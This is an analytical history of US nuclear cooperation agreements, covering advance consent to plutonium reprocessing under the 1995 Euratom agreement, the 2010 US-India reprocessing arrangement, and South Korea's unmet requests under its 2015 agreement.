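### Exports by annual waiver

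Euratom resisted the new agreement that the 1978 Act called for, and successive presidents waived the consent requirement every year so that American exports could continue. The waivers left Euratom little reason to give way. India, by contrast, had lost its American fuel after it refused the Act's new conditions. This was partly a double standard, but the two partners had also refused different things. India rejected full-scope safeguards, which Euratom's members without nuclear weapons already had.

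According to GAO, Euratom's members thought that a strict consent requirement would intrude on their sovereign decisions about their fuel cycles. Delays in American approvals had made them more suspicious over the years. The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995), which asked the member governments to approve the eventual deal, puts the objection in commercial terms. Nuclear power supplied 35 per cent of the Union's electricity. The industry had to plan over decades and feared that American consent rights might grow unpredictably.

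The main worry was that American conditions would extend to fuel from other countries if it was used in American-supplied reactors. American companies had supplied much of Europe's early equipment and licensed the designs of many later reactors. European companies did not want American conditions on their own uranium merely because they had used it in such reactors. Washington eventually conceded that nothing would change in practice here.

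Europe could hold out because it needed American supplies less and less, and a utility that disliked the American terms could increasingly buy elsewhere. The Commission put the average stock of plutonium in the Union in 1994 at 341 tonnes, presumably including plutonium still in spent fuel. About 31 per cent of it, or roughly 106 tonnes, was US-obligated. That was a large amount, but a much smaller share than in Japan, where Milhollin had estimated it at more than 80 per cent.

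The United States wanted to confirm the rights it believed it had acquired through its earlier exports, and to bring the agreement into line with the 1978 Act. It also had to consider Japan and South Korea, which could have asked why they should accept a consent right if Europe had received a permanent exemption. In the message that opens the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1995), President Clinton told Congress that the two sides had accepted the controls as "an important norm for peaceful nuclear commerce" and not because either distrusted the other.

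Negotiations began in March 1992 and took fifteen formal sessions. Early in 1994 the Commission asked the Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, for a waiver. Christopher, who had defended the Tarapur shipments in 1980, refused that June but promised American flexibility. The Americans had already offered advance consent for a defined programme, and the Commission's negotiators then worked to improve that offer until it gave about the same assurances as a waiver.

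### Consent without the word

The two sides signed the new agreement on 7 November 1995. Under article 8(2), reprocessing of US-obligated material "may be carried out pursuant to this Agreement" in facilities that an annex lists. The four facilities were at La Hague and Marcoule in France and at Sellafield and Dounreay in Britain. The Commission's draft of May 1995 also lists nine plants that could convert plutonium and highly enriched uranium or make fuel from them. Three of the nine were in Belgium and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons.

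An "agreed minute", which is part of the agreement, provides that these activities "may proceed" unless the other party suspends them. GAO noted that neither text explicitly uses "consent" or "approval" for what it permits, but its lawyers concluded that the texts still give the approval American law requires. They reasoned that the 1978 Act does not prescribe specific wording, and that the United States authorizes an activity in advance when it agrees in writing that the activity may be carried out. The authorization covers only the listed plants and lasts only while the conditions hold.

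European governments could read the same sentence as a description of what their plants were going to do anyway. They had objected for years to asking permission, and the text did not require it. The two readings diverged most clearly over the clause providing that separated plutonium "may be stored" in facilities with adequate physical protection. GAO counted this as the advance American approval of storage sites that the Act requires. The Commission told the member governments that storage no longer came under the consent mechanism and that only physical protection mattered.

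Either party can change its own list of reprocessing plants. To add one, Euratom sends Washington the plant's name, type, location and capacity. It must also confirm that Euratom safeguards apply, that the physical protection meets the standard and, if the IAEA will inspect the plant, that Euratom and the IAEA have agreed on the arrangements. Under the Commission's draft, the United States can only acknowledge the notice. The same is true for Japan, but Japan must first agree on a safeguards concept with Washington. Euratom only has to give the planned change full consideration if the two sides hold consultations. A new plant could be in a country without nuclear weapons, since the procedure applies to the whole territory of the Community.

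The arrangement is formally reciprocal. Euratom has the same right over European-obligated material in the United States, and the United States keeps its own list of facilities. But the American list in the draft has "None" under reprocessing, so there were no American reprocessing plants for Europe's right to cover. Reciprocity mattered for status, since it let Europe sign as an equal, but it placed almost no constraint on the United States.

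The draft also includes a rule for plutonium of mixed origin. Suppose a reactor built without American equipment burns 30 tonnes of fuel, of which 10 tonnes are US-obligated, and the spent fuel contains 300 kg of plutonium. Only a third of the plutonium, 100 kg, counts as American under article 8. If the reactor had come from the United States under the agreement, all 300 kg would count. The rule makes the American claim predictable, and a utility can reduce the claim by buying fuel elsewhere.

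### Plutonium inside one border

The agreement treats Euratom as a single party, so a shipment from one member state to another is not a retransfer and needs no American consent. Sweden and Finland had joined the Union in January 1995, and the new agreement replaced their own agreements with the United States, under which Washington had kept control of the plutonium. Plutonium from Swedish fuel could now return from La Hague to Sweden without a separate American decision, provided it went to a suitable storage site. The United States thus lost its veto over such transfers because Sweden had joined the Union.

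The United States also loosened its control over exports from the Community. Euratom could now export low-enriched uranium and equipment to any country on an agreed list without asking each time. Spent fuel and plutonium still needed further approval, according to GAO, except for plutonium going to Japan, which the agreement covered for its whole term. The Commission described the new rules as a major improvement on case-by-case consent. Euratom thus accepted a formal American right over reprocessing inside the Community, which had never needed American permission before, in return for having to seek fewer of the approvals it had always needed for exports.

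### A right to suspend

As in Japan's agreement, either party may suspend its advance consent only in an extreme case. The European text requires objective evidence of a danger at least as serious as its listed examples, such as a war that threatens the material. The President must make the decision personally and may not suspend consent because the United States dislikes Europe's choice of fuel cycle.

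The European clause is harder to use than the one in Japan's agreement because a suspension applies to all the approved activities "taken as a whole". If inspectors could not account for some plutonium at one plant in Britain, Washington could not suspend its consent for that plant alone. It would have to suspend consent for the French plants and the Belgian and German fuel factories too, or do nothing.

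Even then, a suspension would not reach most of the material. Washington's consent right covered the inventory from the earlier agreements, which had given the United States no say over reprocessing inside the Community. But under the Commission's draft, if Washington tried to withhold consent, Euratom could choose to treat an amount equal to that entire inventory as if the earlier agreements still applied. It could then keep reprocessing this much, and the suspension would affect only material beyond that amount. US-obligated plutonium amounted to 106 tonnes in 1994, which gives an idea of the scale.

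Clinton told Congress that the United States could suspend its approval if reprocessing ceased to meet the criteria in American law. But the Commission told the member governments that the consent was "de facto" irrevocable, and that it had made sure a later change in American law could not be used to change the terms. The text supports the Commission. American law requires officials to judge whether an approval would significantly increase the risk of proliferation, but the agreed minute lets them act on that judgement only if something has gone badly wrong. GAO also found it difficult to imagine events serious enough to justify a suspension, but noted that the previous agreement had contained no right of suspension.

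### Whether anything was left of the right

GAO concluded in 1988 that Japan's agreement lacked the guarantees of prior approval that the law requires, but in 1996 it concluded that Euratom's agreement had them. GAO recounted its earlier opinion in the 1996 review but didn't really explain the change. It noted that in nearly eight years Congress had not amended the law to limit advance approval.

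The plants in the two cases also differed. The four European reprocessing plants already existed, American officials knew them well, and all four were in countries with nuclear weapons, where timely warning matters least. Japan's list had included unbuilt plants in a country without nuclear weapons. These differences are a good reason to accept the consent for La Hague and Sellafield, but not the procedure for adding plants. Euratom could use that procedure to list a plant that no American official had assessed, which GAO had objected to in Japan's case.

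Euratom's case directly tests Greenberg's argument that consent for a whole term is hardly different from having no consent right, because its earlier agreements gave the United States no such right. La Hague could reprocess US-obligated fuel from a German utility without asking Washington both before and after 1996. After 1996, however, Euratom had to keep a list, send notices and accept that Washington could suspend its consent in an extreme case. GAO was probably right that the text met the statutory minimum, but Greenberg's view is closer to the truth on whether the United States could stop a European plant from separating plutonium. The United States had arguably given up a working veto with Japan, but it had never had one inside the Community. The new agreement gave it the consent right that the Act required and committed it to hardly ever using that right.

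### Three months without an agreement

The old agreement expired at midnight on 31 December 1995. Clinton had sent the new one to Congress only on 29 November. Even if Congress had sat without a break, its 90-day review would have lasted until late February, so a gap was almost certain. Annual waivers could not cover the gap, because they had only excused the old agreement's shortcomings, and that agreement had expired. The new agreement took effect on 12 April 1996.

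GAO reports that during the gap, the United States could not send nuclear material to Euratom and Japan could not send its US-obligated material there. Japan still had advance US consent for these shipments, but for about fifteen weeks no US agreement with Euratom covered the material. Washington could thus interrupt the foreign business of La Hague and Sellafield, even though it had no right to stop the plants from working. Nothing suggests that the gap stopped them from reprocessing fuel they already held.

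The Commission had estimated beforehand that if the gap lasted many years, European companies might lose up to 10 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) in reprocessing and other fuel business, and American companies a similar amount. It expected a short gap to do little harm, partly because most of the foreign spent fuel had already arrived. This suggests that the United States would have had more leverage ten years earlier, when many of those shipments were still to come.

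Each side could therefore hurt the other, but the gap is weak evidence about who would have yielded, because the negotiators had settled the terms before it began and it ended when Congress finished its review. The approaching deadline probably did more to bring them to agreement. Both sides wanted to avoid a long break, and in the last two years before the deadline Washington improved its offer of advance consent and Europe stopped insisting on a waiver.

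### What Washington can trace

To use even a limited consent right, the United States has to know where its material is. In December 1994 GAO found that it often didn't. The Energy Department's computer system recorded exports, but it didn't track material moved between plants within a foreign country or show whether a partner had used the fuel in a reactor or reprocessed it. The system depended on what partners reported, and none of the agreements then in force required them to report transfers between their own facilities.

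The new agreement did not solve this problem. In 1996 the two sides were negotiating an arrangement under which Euratom would report its total amount of US-origin material once a year, without breaking it down by country or plant. If Euratom reported 100 tonnes of obligated plutonium, for example, Washington could not tell from the figure whether any of it was in Germany, or whether an unlisted plant had processed some of it. To find out, Washington would have to rely on Euratom's and the IAEA's inspectors, its own intelligence or what the Europeans chose to tell it.

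American conditions also apply to quantities of material more than to particular atoms. The agreement treats equivalent material as interchangeable and allows the parties to exchange obligations on paper. If a company has a tonne of American-labelled uranium in one country and an identical unlabelled tonne in another, it may be able to swap the labels and save the cost of shipping. This is sensible for trade, and the amount under American conditions stays the same as long as the totals are right. But an inspector at a plant cannot tell whether the consent right applies to material by examining it, because that information is only in the accounts, which Euratom keeps.

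GAO returned to the subject in 2011 and found that American agencies still could not fully account for US nuclear material overseas, partly because the agreements did not require partners to report on it systematically.

### After the thirty years

The agreement's initial term ended on 12 April 2026. It renews automatically for five years at a time unless one party gives six months' notice before a period ends. Notice to leave in 2026 was due by October 2025, and neither party appears to have given it. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin still listed the Euratom agreement, with automatic five-year renewals. The current period therefore runs to April 2031, and the advance consent continues with it. The United States has less freedom to end this agreement than its agreement with Japan, which either side can now end at any time on six months' notice.

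The drafters also tried to prevent another dispute like the one over Tarapur about which terms would survive the end of the agreement. According to Clinton's message, safeguards, the promise of peaceful use, physical protection and the American right to approve retransfers would continue, but the message does not list the consent right over reprocessing. Under the Commission's draft, the two sides would first try to agree on whether that right survives. If they could not, the earlier inventory would return to its old terms, and three arbitrators would decide about the rest under international law. The agreement would stay in force until they ruled, so the United States could not end it and immediately forbid reprocessing. If the arbitrators found that the right had ended, the United States could demand its material back but would have to pay market value for it.

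Britain left Euratom when it left the European Union, and its own agreement with the United States, signed in May 2018, took effect on 31 December 2020. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists its expiry date as 31 December 2050. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force has a presidential exemption from section 123, so the British one must also require American approval for reprocessing. The statute allows the United States to give that approval in advance, as it did for Sellafield in 1995, or to decide each request separately.

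The choice matters less now than it would have then, because Sellafield stopped reprocessing in 2022. But Britain still has a large stock of separated plutonium, including much of Japan's, and the statutory guarantee also covers changes to plutonium's form or content. Britain would therefore need American approval to turn US-obligated plutonium into a waste form for burial, whether the agreement already gives that approval or Britain has to ask for it.

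## The 2010 reprocessing arrangement with India

By 2008 the United States had given only Japan and the Euratom countries advance consent to reprocess US-obligated fuel on their own territory. Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, traces this limit to a 1982 American policy decision and writes that Washington at first refused to make an exception for India. Unlike Japan and the Euratom members, India had never joined the NPT, and it had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

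President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh nevertheless agreed in July 2005 to restore civil nuclear trade. India would put some of its power reactors under IAEA safeguards and keep its military sites closed to inspectors. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the President waive the requirement for full-scope safeguards that had ended American fuel supplies to Tarapur. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's 1974 test, made an exception for India in September 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* records that the House then approved the new agreement for cooperation by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. The agreement took effect on 6 December 2008.

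### Consent that waited for a plant

Article 6(iii) of the agreement grants consent to reprocess but postpones its use. "To bring these rights into effect", India must build a new national reprocessing plant that handles only safeguarded material, and the two governments must agree on "arrangements and procedures" for reprocessing there. India may use the separated plutonium only in national facilities under IAEA safeguards.

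The word "new" ruled out the plants India already had. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States and India sign an agreement on reprocessing* (2010) lists three, at Trombay, Tarapur and Kalpakkam, with a combined capacity of 250 tonnes of fuel a year. Inspectors can count all the plutonium in a plant dedicated to safeguarded fuel, but if the plant also took unsafeguarded fuel, they would have to work out which plutonium they were entitled to count.

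India wanted the consent partly for its energy plans. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) describes a three-stage programme in which India burns natural uranium in ordinary reactors, then reprocesses the spent fuel for plutonium to use in the second stage. The third stage would run on thorium, of which India has about six times as much as uranium. India also insisted on long-term consent as a sign that it was an advanced nuclear state, according to Horner's *India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing*.

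The agreement also addresses which of its terms would survive its end, a question that had divided the two governments over Tarapur. Article 16 keeps article 6 in force for as long as any of the material remains in India, so India could not wait for the agreement to expire and then reprocess without conditions. But the American consent in article 6 would presumably survive too, and article 16 does not preserve article 14, which contains the right to suspend that consent. On a literal reading, an American president who wanted to stop Indian reprocessing would do better to suspend the consent, or demand the material back, before ending the agreement.

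### The deadlines

Once either government asks for talks on the procedures, article 6 requires the talks to begin within six months and conclude "within one year". India probably wanted these deadlines because of its experience at Tarapur. The 1963 agreement set no deadline for the joint determination, so the United States could leave the spent fuel in storage for decades without ever refusing consent. Without deadlines, the new consent could easily have stalled in the same way, because it depended on a further agreement.

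The 2008 agreement has similar time limits for trade. An authority that cannot process a licence application within two months must explain the delay if the applicant's government asks. After a refusal, or a delay of more than four months, that government can call for urgent consultations, which must take place within 30 days.

If the one-year deadline in article 6 had passed without a result, India could have accused the United States of a breach. It still could not have started reprocessing, because silence does not count as approval under that article.

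India asked for talks on 3 February 2009. The two sides met in July and October and finished on 29 March 2010. At the signing in July 2010, Under Secretary of State William Burns said they had finished six months ahead of schedule (*US Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs Mr. William Burns remarks*), and the Indian ambassador, Meera Shankar, said they had finished well within the year (*Ambassador Ms. Meera Shankar's remarks at the signing of the Agreement*). Whether they met the one-year deadline depends on when the year began. They were nearly eight weeks late if it began with India's request, but about four months early if it began with the July 2009 meeting. Burns's six months fits only a count from October. The ambiguity did no harm because neither government wanted to complain, but a deadline that can be read as falling on dates eight months apart would be of little help in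 a dispute.

India had stronger means of speeding up the talks. It would not sign contracts with American companies until it had the reprocessing arrangement, much as Washington had withheld fuel in the Tarapur years to change India's policy. An American trade group thought the business might be worth $130 billion by 2030.

### Two plants and perhaps a third

To use a new plant under the arrangement, India must notify Washington of the plant's owner, type, location and planned capacity, and confirm that it has agreed on safeguards with the IAEA and will physically protect the plant. As with Japan, the United States may only acknowledge the notice, within 30 days, but India can add no more than two plants this way.

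The United States had wanted one plant, and the reference to "a" facility in article 6 seems to reflect that. India had set aside two sites for American reactors, Mithi Virdi in Gujarat on the west coast and Kovvada in Andhra Pradesh on the east. It argued that a reprocessing plant at each site would avoid moving spent fuel and plutonium across the country in shipments that terrorists might attack. The argument about transport is reasonable, but India would then have to guard plutonium at two plants. Fred McGoldrick, a former State Department negotiator whom Horner interviewed, thought the number of plants mattered much less than the decision to give India long-term consent.

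The limit applies to plants, not their output. The consent extends to "future expansion, modifications, renovations or additions", so India could enlarge both plants without asking for consent again. The Hindu reported that Indian officials valued the clause for this reason.

India would need a new American decision to add a third plant. In article 1, both governments promise to "pursue the steps necessary" to permit more plants, consistent with their own laws. The Department of Energy's *Office of International Regimes and Agreements; Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2010) confirms that each addition would require another subsequent arrangement, which would have to go to Congress. The United States could therefore still refuse, but it would have to explain how refusing fits its promise.

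### What inspectors and visitors may see

Most of the arrangement's technical detail concerns the IAEA. India must give the agency design information as early as possible and avoid design features that would prevent effective safeguards. Its operators must clear the process lines every year so that inspectors can measure what was in them. If the agency asks, India must also include an on-site laboratory where inspectors can analyse samples. These terms address the best American objection to PREFRE, that its measurements were too poor to reveal a large diversion. The arrangement sets them before construction, when changes to a plant are cheapest.

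American officials get much less access than the IAEA. They may visit each plant within six months of its start and once in every five-year period after that, so a plant that ran for 30 years would receive about seven routine visits. A team of no more than ten may see the perimeter, its entry points and the central alarm station, and write a confidential joint report with its hosts. The team may not bring equipment, and India can keep it away from sensitive areas. American officials could learn from such a visit whether the fence and the alarms were adequate, but not whether any plutonium was missing.

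The arrangement also does not limit how much plutonium India may accumulate. India promises only to take into account the proliferation risk and the balance between supply and demand.

### How either side can suspend the consent

Either government may suspend reprocessing of US-obligated material in "exceptional circumstances". It must first determine that continuing would seriously threaten its national security or the physical protection of the plant or its material, and that suspension is "an unavoidable measure". Under an agreed minute, neither government may suspend reprocessing over differences about fuel-cycle choices, for commercial advantage, or to hinder the other's peaceful programme.

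Suppose Washington learns of a credible plan to steal plutonium from one of the two plants. The President, or someone at that level, must decide whether to suspend consent to reprocessing there. The United States must first consult India and consider how a suspension would affect India's electricity supply. It then gives its reasons in writing. The suspension covers only that plant, which may go on reprocessing fuel that carries no American obligations. If the suspension starts on 1 January, the two governments must review it at the highest level by 1 April, when it lapses unless Washington extends it in writing. If it is still in force after 1 July, they must discuss compensation for India's losses.

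Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications* treats "unavoidable measure" as a separate ground and concludes that either side can suspend for any reason. This is a misreading, because the word "and" joins the two conditions, so a government has to meet both. But Harvey is right that the terms are looser than Japan's or Euratom's in one respect. Euratom's agreement requires objective evidence of a grave danger, whereas under the Indian arrangement each government decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and no court or arbitrator reviews the decision.

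The arrangement doesn't mention nuclear tests. Hibbs reports that India refused to list a test as a ground for suspension because it did not want to repeat the Tarapur experience. McGoldrick thought the wording still left the United States enough "wiggle room" to suspend after a test, by arguing that the test cast doubt on the purpose of the reprocessing.

The United States also has a slower route under the main agreement, which lets it give a year's notice of termination, stop cooperating if consultations fail, and demand the return of its material at market value. A congressional source told Horner that the negotiators had deliberately made the termination provisions of the two texts "conflicting". If they do conflict, the main agreement prevails.

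### The review in Congress

When Congress approved the main agreement in 2008, it gave itself 30 days of continuous session, twice the usual period, to consider any reprocessing arrangement with India. It also required a report with the arrangement's full text and the reasons for it. As with Japan's agreement, opponents could block the arrangement only by joint resolution.

Congress added an unusual condition that the President certify that the United States would "pursue efforts" to make other suppliers demand similar terms from India. An American consent right would have little effect if India could buy reactors and fuel from countries with weaker terms. France had not objected to Indian reprocessing in 1982, and after 2008 French and Russian companies were competing for Indian orders. But the law required only that the United States try, and India had already signed agreements with France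 and Russia by the end of 2008.

Energy Secretary Steven Chu sent the arrangement to Congress on 11 May 2010, with an assessment that it would neither increase the risk of proliferation nor help India's nuclear programme. Congress passed no resolution against it. Burns and Shankar signed it on 30 July.

### The dispute over its merits

The American case rested on where India could reprocess. Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator of the main agreement, stressed in Iran Watch's *Press Briefing with Undersecretary for Political Affairs R. Nicolas Burns* (2007) that India would have to build a safeguarded plant before the consent had any effect. He argued that the deal as a whole strengthened the non-proliferation system, because the IAEA would inspect most of India's civil reactors for the first time.

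American arms-control groups disagreed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *One Down, Two to Go* (2010) warned of a greater risk of proliferation and nuclear terrorism. Harvey pointed to India's shortage of uranium. By the estimates he cites, India's power reactors needed about 430 tonnes a year and its weapons reactors and enrichment plants another 45, while its mines produced only 300. Imports could cover the 175-tonne shortage, so India would no longer have to choose between generating electricity and making weapons. His argument is a serious objection to selling India fuel, but a weak one to letting India reprocess that fuel, because the recovered plutonium would stay under safeguards. India's existing plants could also already separate plutonium for weapons without American permission.

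Hibbs mainly criticized the arrangement for weakening the rules on nuclear trade. Countries had joined the NPT partly to gain access to that trade. India was now getting the same access while keeping its weapons, along with consent to reprocess, which most NPT members lacked. Hibbs thought other governments would conclude that the treaty no longer governed nuclear trade. He also thought Pakistan was about to expand its arsenal. He believed Washington could have reduced the resentment by persuading India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop making material for bombs. He does not show that India would have agreed, and its refusal even to mention tests in the arrangement suggests that it would not have.

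The complaint in India was that Washington had kept too much power. In a commentary published with the *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, the Indian strategic analyst Brahma Chellaney called the American right to suspend unfettered. India had no binding guarantee of fuel and no tribunal to appeal to, and after six months of suspension it would get talks about compensation but no right to receive it. Chellaney also pointed out that the United States claims a right of consent over the reprocessing of foreign fuel used in American-supplied reactors. If Washington stopped supplying fuel and withdrew its consent, India could refuel those reactors from elsewhere but still could not reprocess the spent fuel.

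"Unfettered" overstates the American right to suspend, since Washington has to consult, give reasons and justify every extension. But Chellaney was right that India had no legal way to overturn a suspension. If India thought an American determination was dishonest, it could only protest, cancel orders or reprocess in defiance.

### A permission without a plant

Neither plant existed in June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and neither appears to be operating in 2026. Kerr and Nikitin, writing in September 2026, still describe the arrangement as a set of conditions for new plants and mention no reprocessing under it. This is weak evidence that neither plant is operating, since their subject is the law, and it doesn't show whether India has begun to build one. But it is consistent with the fact that India has had little or no US-obligated material to reprocess, apart from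 the old stock at Tarapur. India seems to have reprocessed none under the arrangement.

The trade the arrangement was meant to serve largely failed to develop. In August 2010, a month after the signing, India's Parliament adopted a law that made suppliers as well as operators liable for reactor accidents. American companies, which have no government to pay such claims for them, were reluctant to sell reactors there, and no new American power reactor has started up in India since. A utility has no reason to pay for a plant to reprocess fuel from American reactors if it doesn't have any.

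The unused permission shows what the two governments were willing to sign. India accepted a limit on the number of plants, American visitors and a right of suspension, and Washington gave a country outside the NPT much of what it had given Japan. It also shows that consent in advance does not by itself produce any plutonium. It does not show whether the IAEA would detect a diversion at one of these plants, or whether India would stop reprocessing if Washington told it to. Because India has not reprocessed any fuel under the arrangement, supporters cannot count sixteen years without a known diversion as a success for its safeguards. Critics also have no grounds to blame the arrangement for plutonium that India made elsewhere.

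The main agreement runs until December 2048 and then renews for ten years at a time, so India still has decades to build the plants.

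## South Korea and consent withheld

India has not yet used its permission to reprocess. South Korea, an American ally with a large fleet of reactors and no nuclear weapons, has asked for similar permission for more than a decade without getting it.

South Korea first tried to acquire a reprocessing plant in 1975, when it arranged to buy a small one from France. President Park Chung-hee was secretly trying to develop nuclear weapons, and American officials suspected he wanted the plant for that purpose. They threatened to hold up financing for the country's second power reactor and warned that the purchase would damage the alliance. South Korea dropped the deal in early 1976. Prior consent played little part, because the country had not yet started its first power reactor and had hardly any American fuel to reprocess.

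In 1992 South Korea went further and agreed with North Korea that neither would possess reprocessing or enrichment plants (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement with the Republic of Korea*, 2015). North Korea kept the reprocessing plant it already had and later built an enrichment plant. South Korea has built neither kind of plant.

By the early 2010s, South Korea's agreement for cooperation with the United States was about to expire, and Seoul wanted the next one to allow pyroprocessing, a high-temperature form of reprocessing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington objected because of its general non-proliferation policy and because reprocessing might complicate other security issues on the peninsula. In April 2013 the two governments announced that they would extend the old agreement by two years to gain time, and they did so in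 March 2014. A lapse could have interrupted American exports for the four reactors that South Korea was building in the United Arab Emirates, and it would have hurt American companies. *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman on the President’s Submission* (Countryman, 2015), the State Department's account of the new agreement for the Senate, put their share of that project at about $2 billion.

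### What the 2015 agreement allows

The two governments signed the new agreement on 15 June 2015. It gives advance consent for some activities and postpones the decision on others:

| Activity with US-obligated material | Position under the agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Sending spent fuel abroad for reprocessing | Consent given in advance |
| First stage of pyroprocessing, without separating plutonium | Consent given in advance |
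| The rest of pyroprocessing, or any other reprocessing in South Korea | Needs a further written agreement |
| Enriching uranium up to 20 per cent | Needs a further written agreement |
| Enriching uranium above 20 per cent | Prohibited |

*U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Nikitin and Holt, 2015) describes South Korea's permission to ship fuel abroad, which resembles what Sweden, Norway and Finland received in the 1980s. Nikitin and Holt explain that the second permission covers only the first stage of pyroprocessing, in which operators turn spent oxide fuel into metal in a bath of molten salt. This stage leaves the plutonium in the metal with the other elements. The later stages use an electric current to separate most of the uranium, and then a mixture of plutonium and similar heavy elements called actinides.

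Consent for anything more has to come through the High-Level Bilateral Commission, a standing body led by the US Deputy Secretary of Energy and a South Korean vice foreign minister. It has four working groups, on spent fuel, fuel supply, nuclear security and exports. The commission can study a proposal and identify an acceptable option, but it cannot give consent. Countryman told the Senate that consent would require satisfactory studies and a new written agreement, and that the Energy Secretary would have the final say on whether it significantly increased the risk of proliferation.

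The Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Sign Civil Nuclear Pact* (2015) lists the conditions for pyroprocessing, which must be technically feasible, economically viable and acceptable on non-proliferation grounds. Both governments must also agree that it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation and that they would detect a diversion in time. Finally, it must not build up a stock of separated actinides larger than the country reasonably needs. A former American official said no other agreement contained this last condition. He explained that American officials "don't want to see another Japan happen".

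The condition on stocks may be the hardest for South Korea to meet. The usual plan is to burn the actinides in fast reactors, but South Korea has none in operation. Until it builds one, it can hardly claim to need more than research quantities of actinides. Even with perfect safeguards, a large pyroprocessing plant would therefore have to wait for reactors that exist only as designs.

A congressional analyst told the Arms Control Association that the agreement was "intended to allow each side to spin it positively". Washington could say that it had not consented to pyroprocessing, and Seoul could say that consent was still possible. Most American agreements run for at least 30 years, but Seoul insisted on 20, with a single five-year extension, so that it could reopen the question sooner. With the extension, the agreement will expire in 2040.

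### The joint study

In 2011, before settling the new agreement, South Korea and the United States began a ten-year Joint Fuel Cycle Study of pyroprocessing and other ways to manage spent fuel. Even the study needed American approval. In a May 2013 Federal Register notice, the Energy Department classed the technology as sensitive because it included unpublished information important for designing a reprocessing plant. The department therefore put the transfer of information through the consultation and review used for subsequent arrangements.

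The partners completed their joint report in 2021 but have not published it in full, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers concluded about costs or about whether inspectors could accurately measure plutonium mixed with other actinides. South Korea took the results as grounds to continue its research, but the United States did not give consent. Under the 2015 agreement, the two governments only have to consult "as promptly as possible" about the options once the study ends, and five years later they still had not agreed on one.

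The study let both governments avoid an open quarrel. Washington never had to refuse a request for a particular plant, and Seoul could keep its scientists at work. But while the study lasted, it had the same practical effect as a refusal.

### Seoul's case

South Korea's oldest argument for pyroprocessing is that it is running out of space to store spent fuel. Its government estimated in 2023 that the first storage pools would be full by about 2030, and people who live near the power stations oppose new storage there. Pyroprocessing would remove the uranium, which makes up most of the fuel's weight, and leave less material to bury deep underground.

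This is a reason to continue research, but no commercial pyroprocessing plant could be ready in time to relieve the spent fuel pools, so South Korea will need more storage whatever Washington decides. It would also have to store any separated actinides until there were reactors to burn them.

The argument about energy security has grown more urgent since the Iran war of 2026 disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Connery (2026), in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, notes that South Korea imports about 94 per cent of its energy and gets around 70 per cent of its crude oil from the Middle East. Connery, a former director of nuclear energy policy at the US National Security Council, thinks this dependence strengthens Seoul's requests for both enrichment and reprocessing. It does strengthen the case for nuclear power and for a secure supply of enriched uranium. But South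 Korea's present reactors run on uranium, and it has no industry that turns plutonium into fuel, so it would be many years before reprocessing could protect the country from a supply interruption.

South Korea also exports reactors and would like to offer customers the fuel. For now it is securing supplies in the United States. Connery reports that the country's state nuclear company has bought enrichment services from the American firm Centrus and is working with it on new capacity in Ohio. That reduces the economic need for a Korean enrichment plant, which might also compete with the American plants Washington is investing in.

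The third argument is about status. Japan has had programmatic consent since 1988, and South Korean negotiators wanted the same. South Korea had to ask permission for work that Japan could do on its own authority, although both countries were American allies, members of the NPT and builders of advanced reactors.

### The case against

The United States mainly worries that South Korea might one day want nuclear weapons. Davenport (2025) notes in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that the country already has ballistic missiles powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead. The most important thing it lacks is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. The US Energy Department put the country on its list of "sensitive" countries in December 2024, while Yoon was facing impeachment.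 His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has not called for nuclear weapons, but the public debate about them continues.

South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments were another, older reason for caution. In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. These quantities were militarily useless, and South Korea has since accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection rules, the Additional Protocol. But the experiments show that researchers at a state institute could do such work for years without Washington or the inspectors knowing.

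South Korean officials answer that pyroprocessing is safer than ordinary reprocessing because the plutonium stays mixed with other actinides, but Washington still treats it as a form of reprocessing. Carter's advisers had been similarly sceptical of coprocessing at Tokai Mura. If South Korea broke its promises, the United States could demand its material back, but Davenport doubts that it could enforce this quickly enough.

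Both sides can cite North Korea. Its weapons make a South Korean bomb more tempting, which makes American officials more cautious about plutonium in the South. But North Korea broke the 1992 declaration long ago, so South Koreans can reasonably ask why they should still be bound by it. If Seoul abandoned the declaration too, it would be harder to demand that Pyongyang return to it.

### Selective consent

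In South Korea, many people see the American position as discriminatory. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) made this complaint in July, after Washington signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. According to Connery, the reported text does not ban enrichment or reprocessing and may provide for a joint study of enrichment, perhaps in a plant that Americans would run. Saudi Arabia has no commercial reactors and has resisted stronger safeguards, while South Korea has applied the Additional Protocol since 2004.

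The Saudi comparison is weaker than it looks, because a text without a ban still leaves the American consent right in place, and a joint study of a possible future plant is roughly what South Korea received in 2015. The comparison also concerns enrichment more than reprocessing. Japan, Euratom and India are better examples for Seoul because they have consent for the life of their agreements. When South Korea signed in 2015, Congress was also considering an agreement that would give China similar consent.

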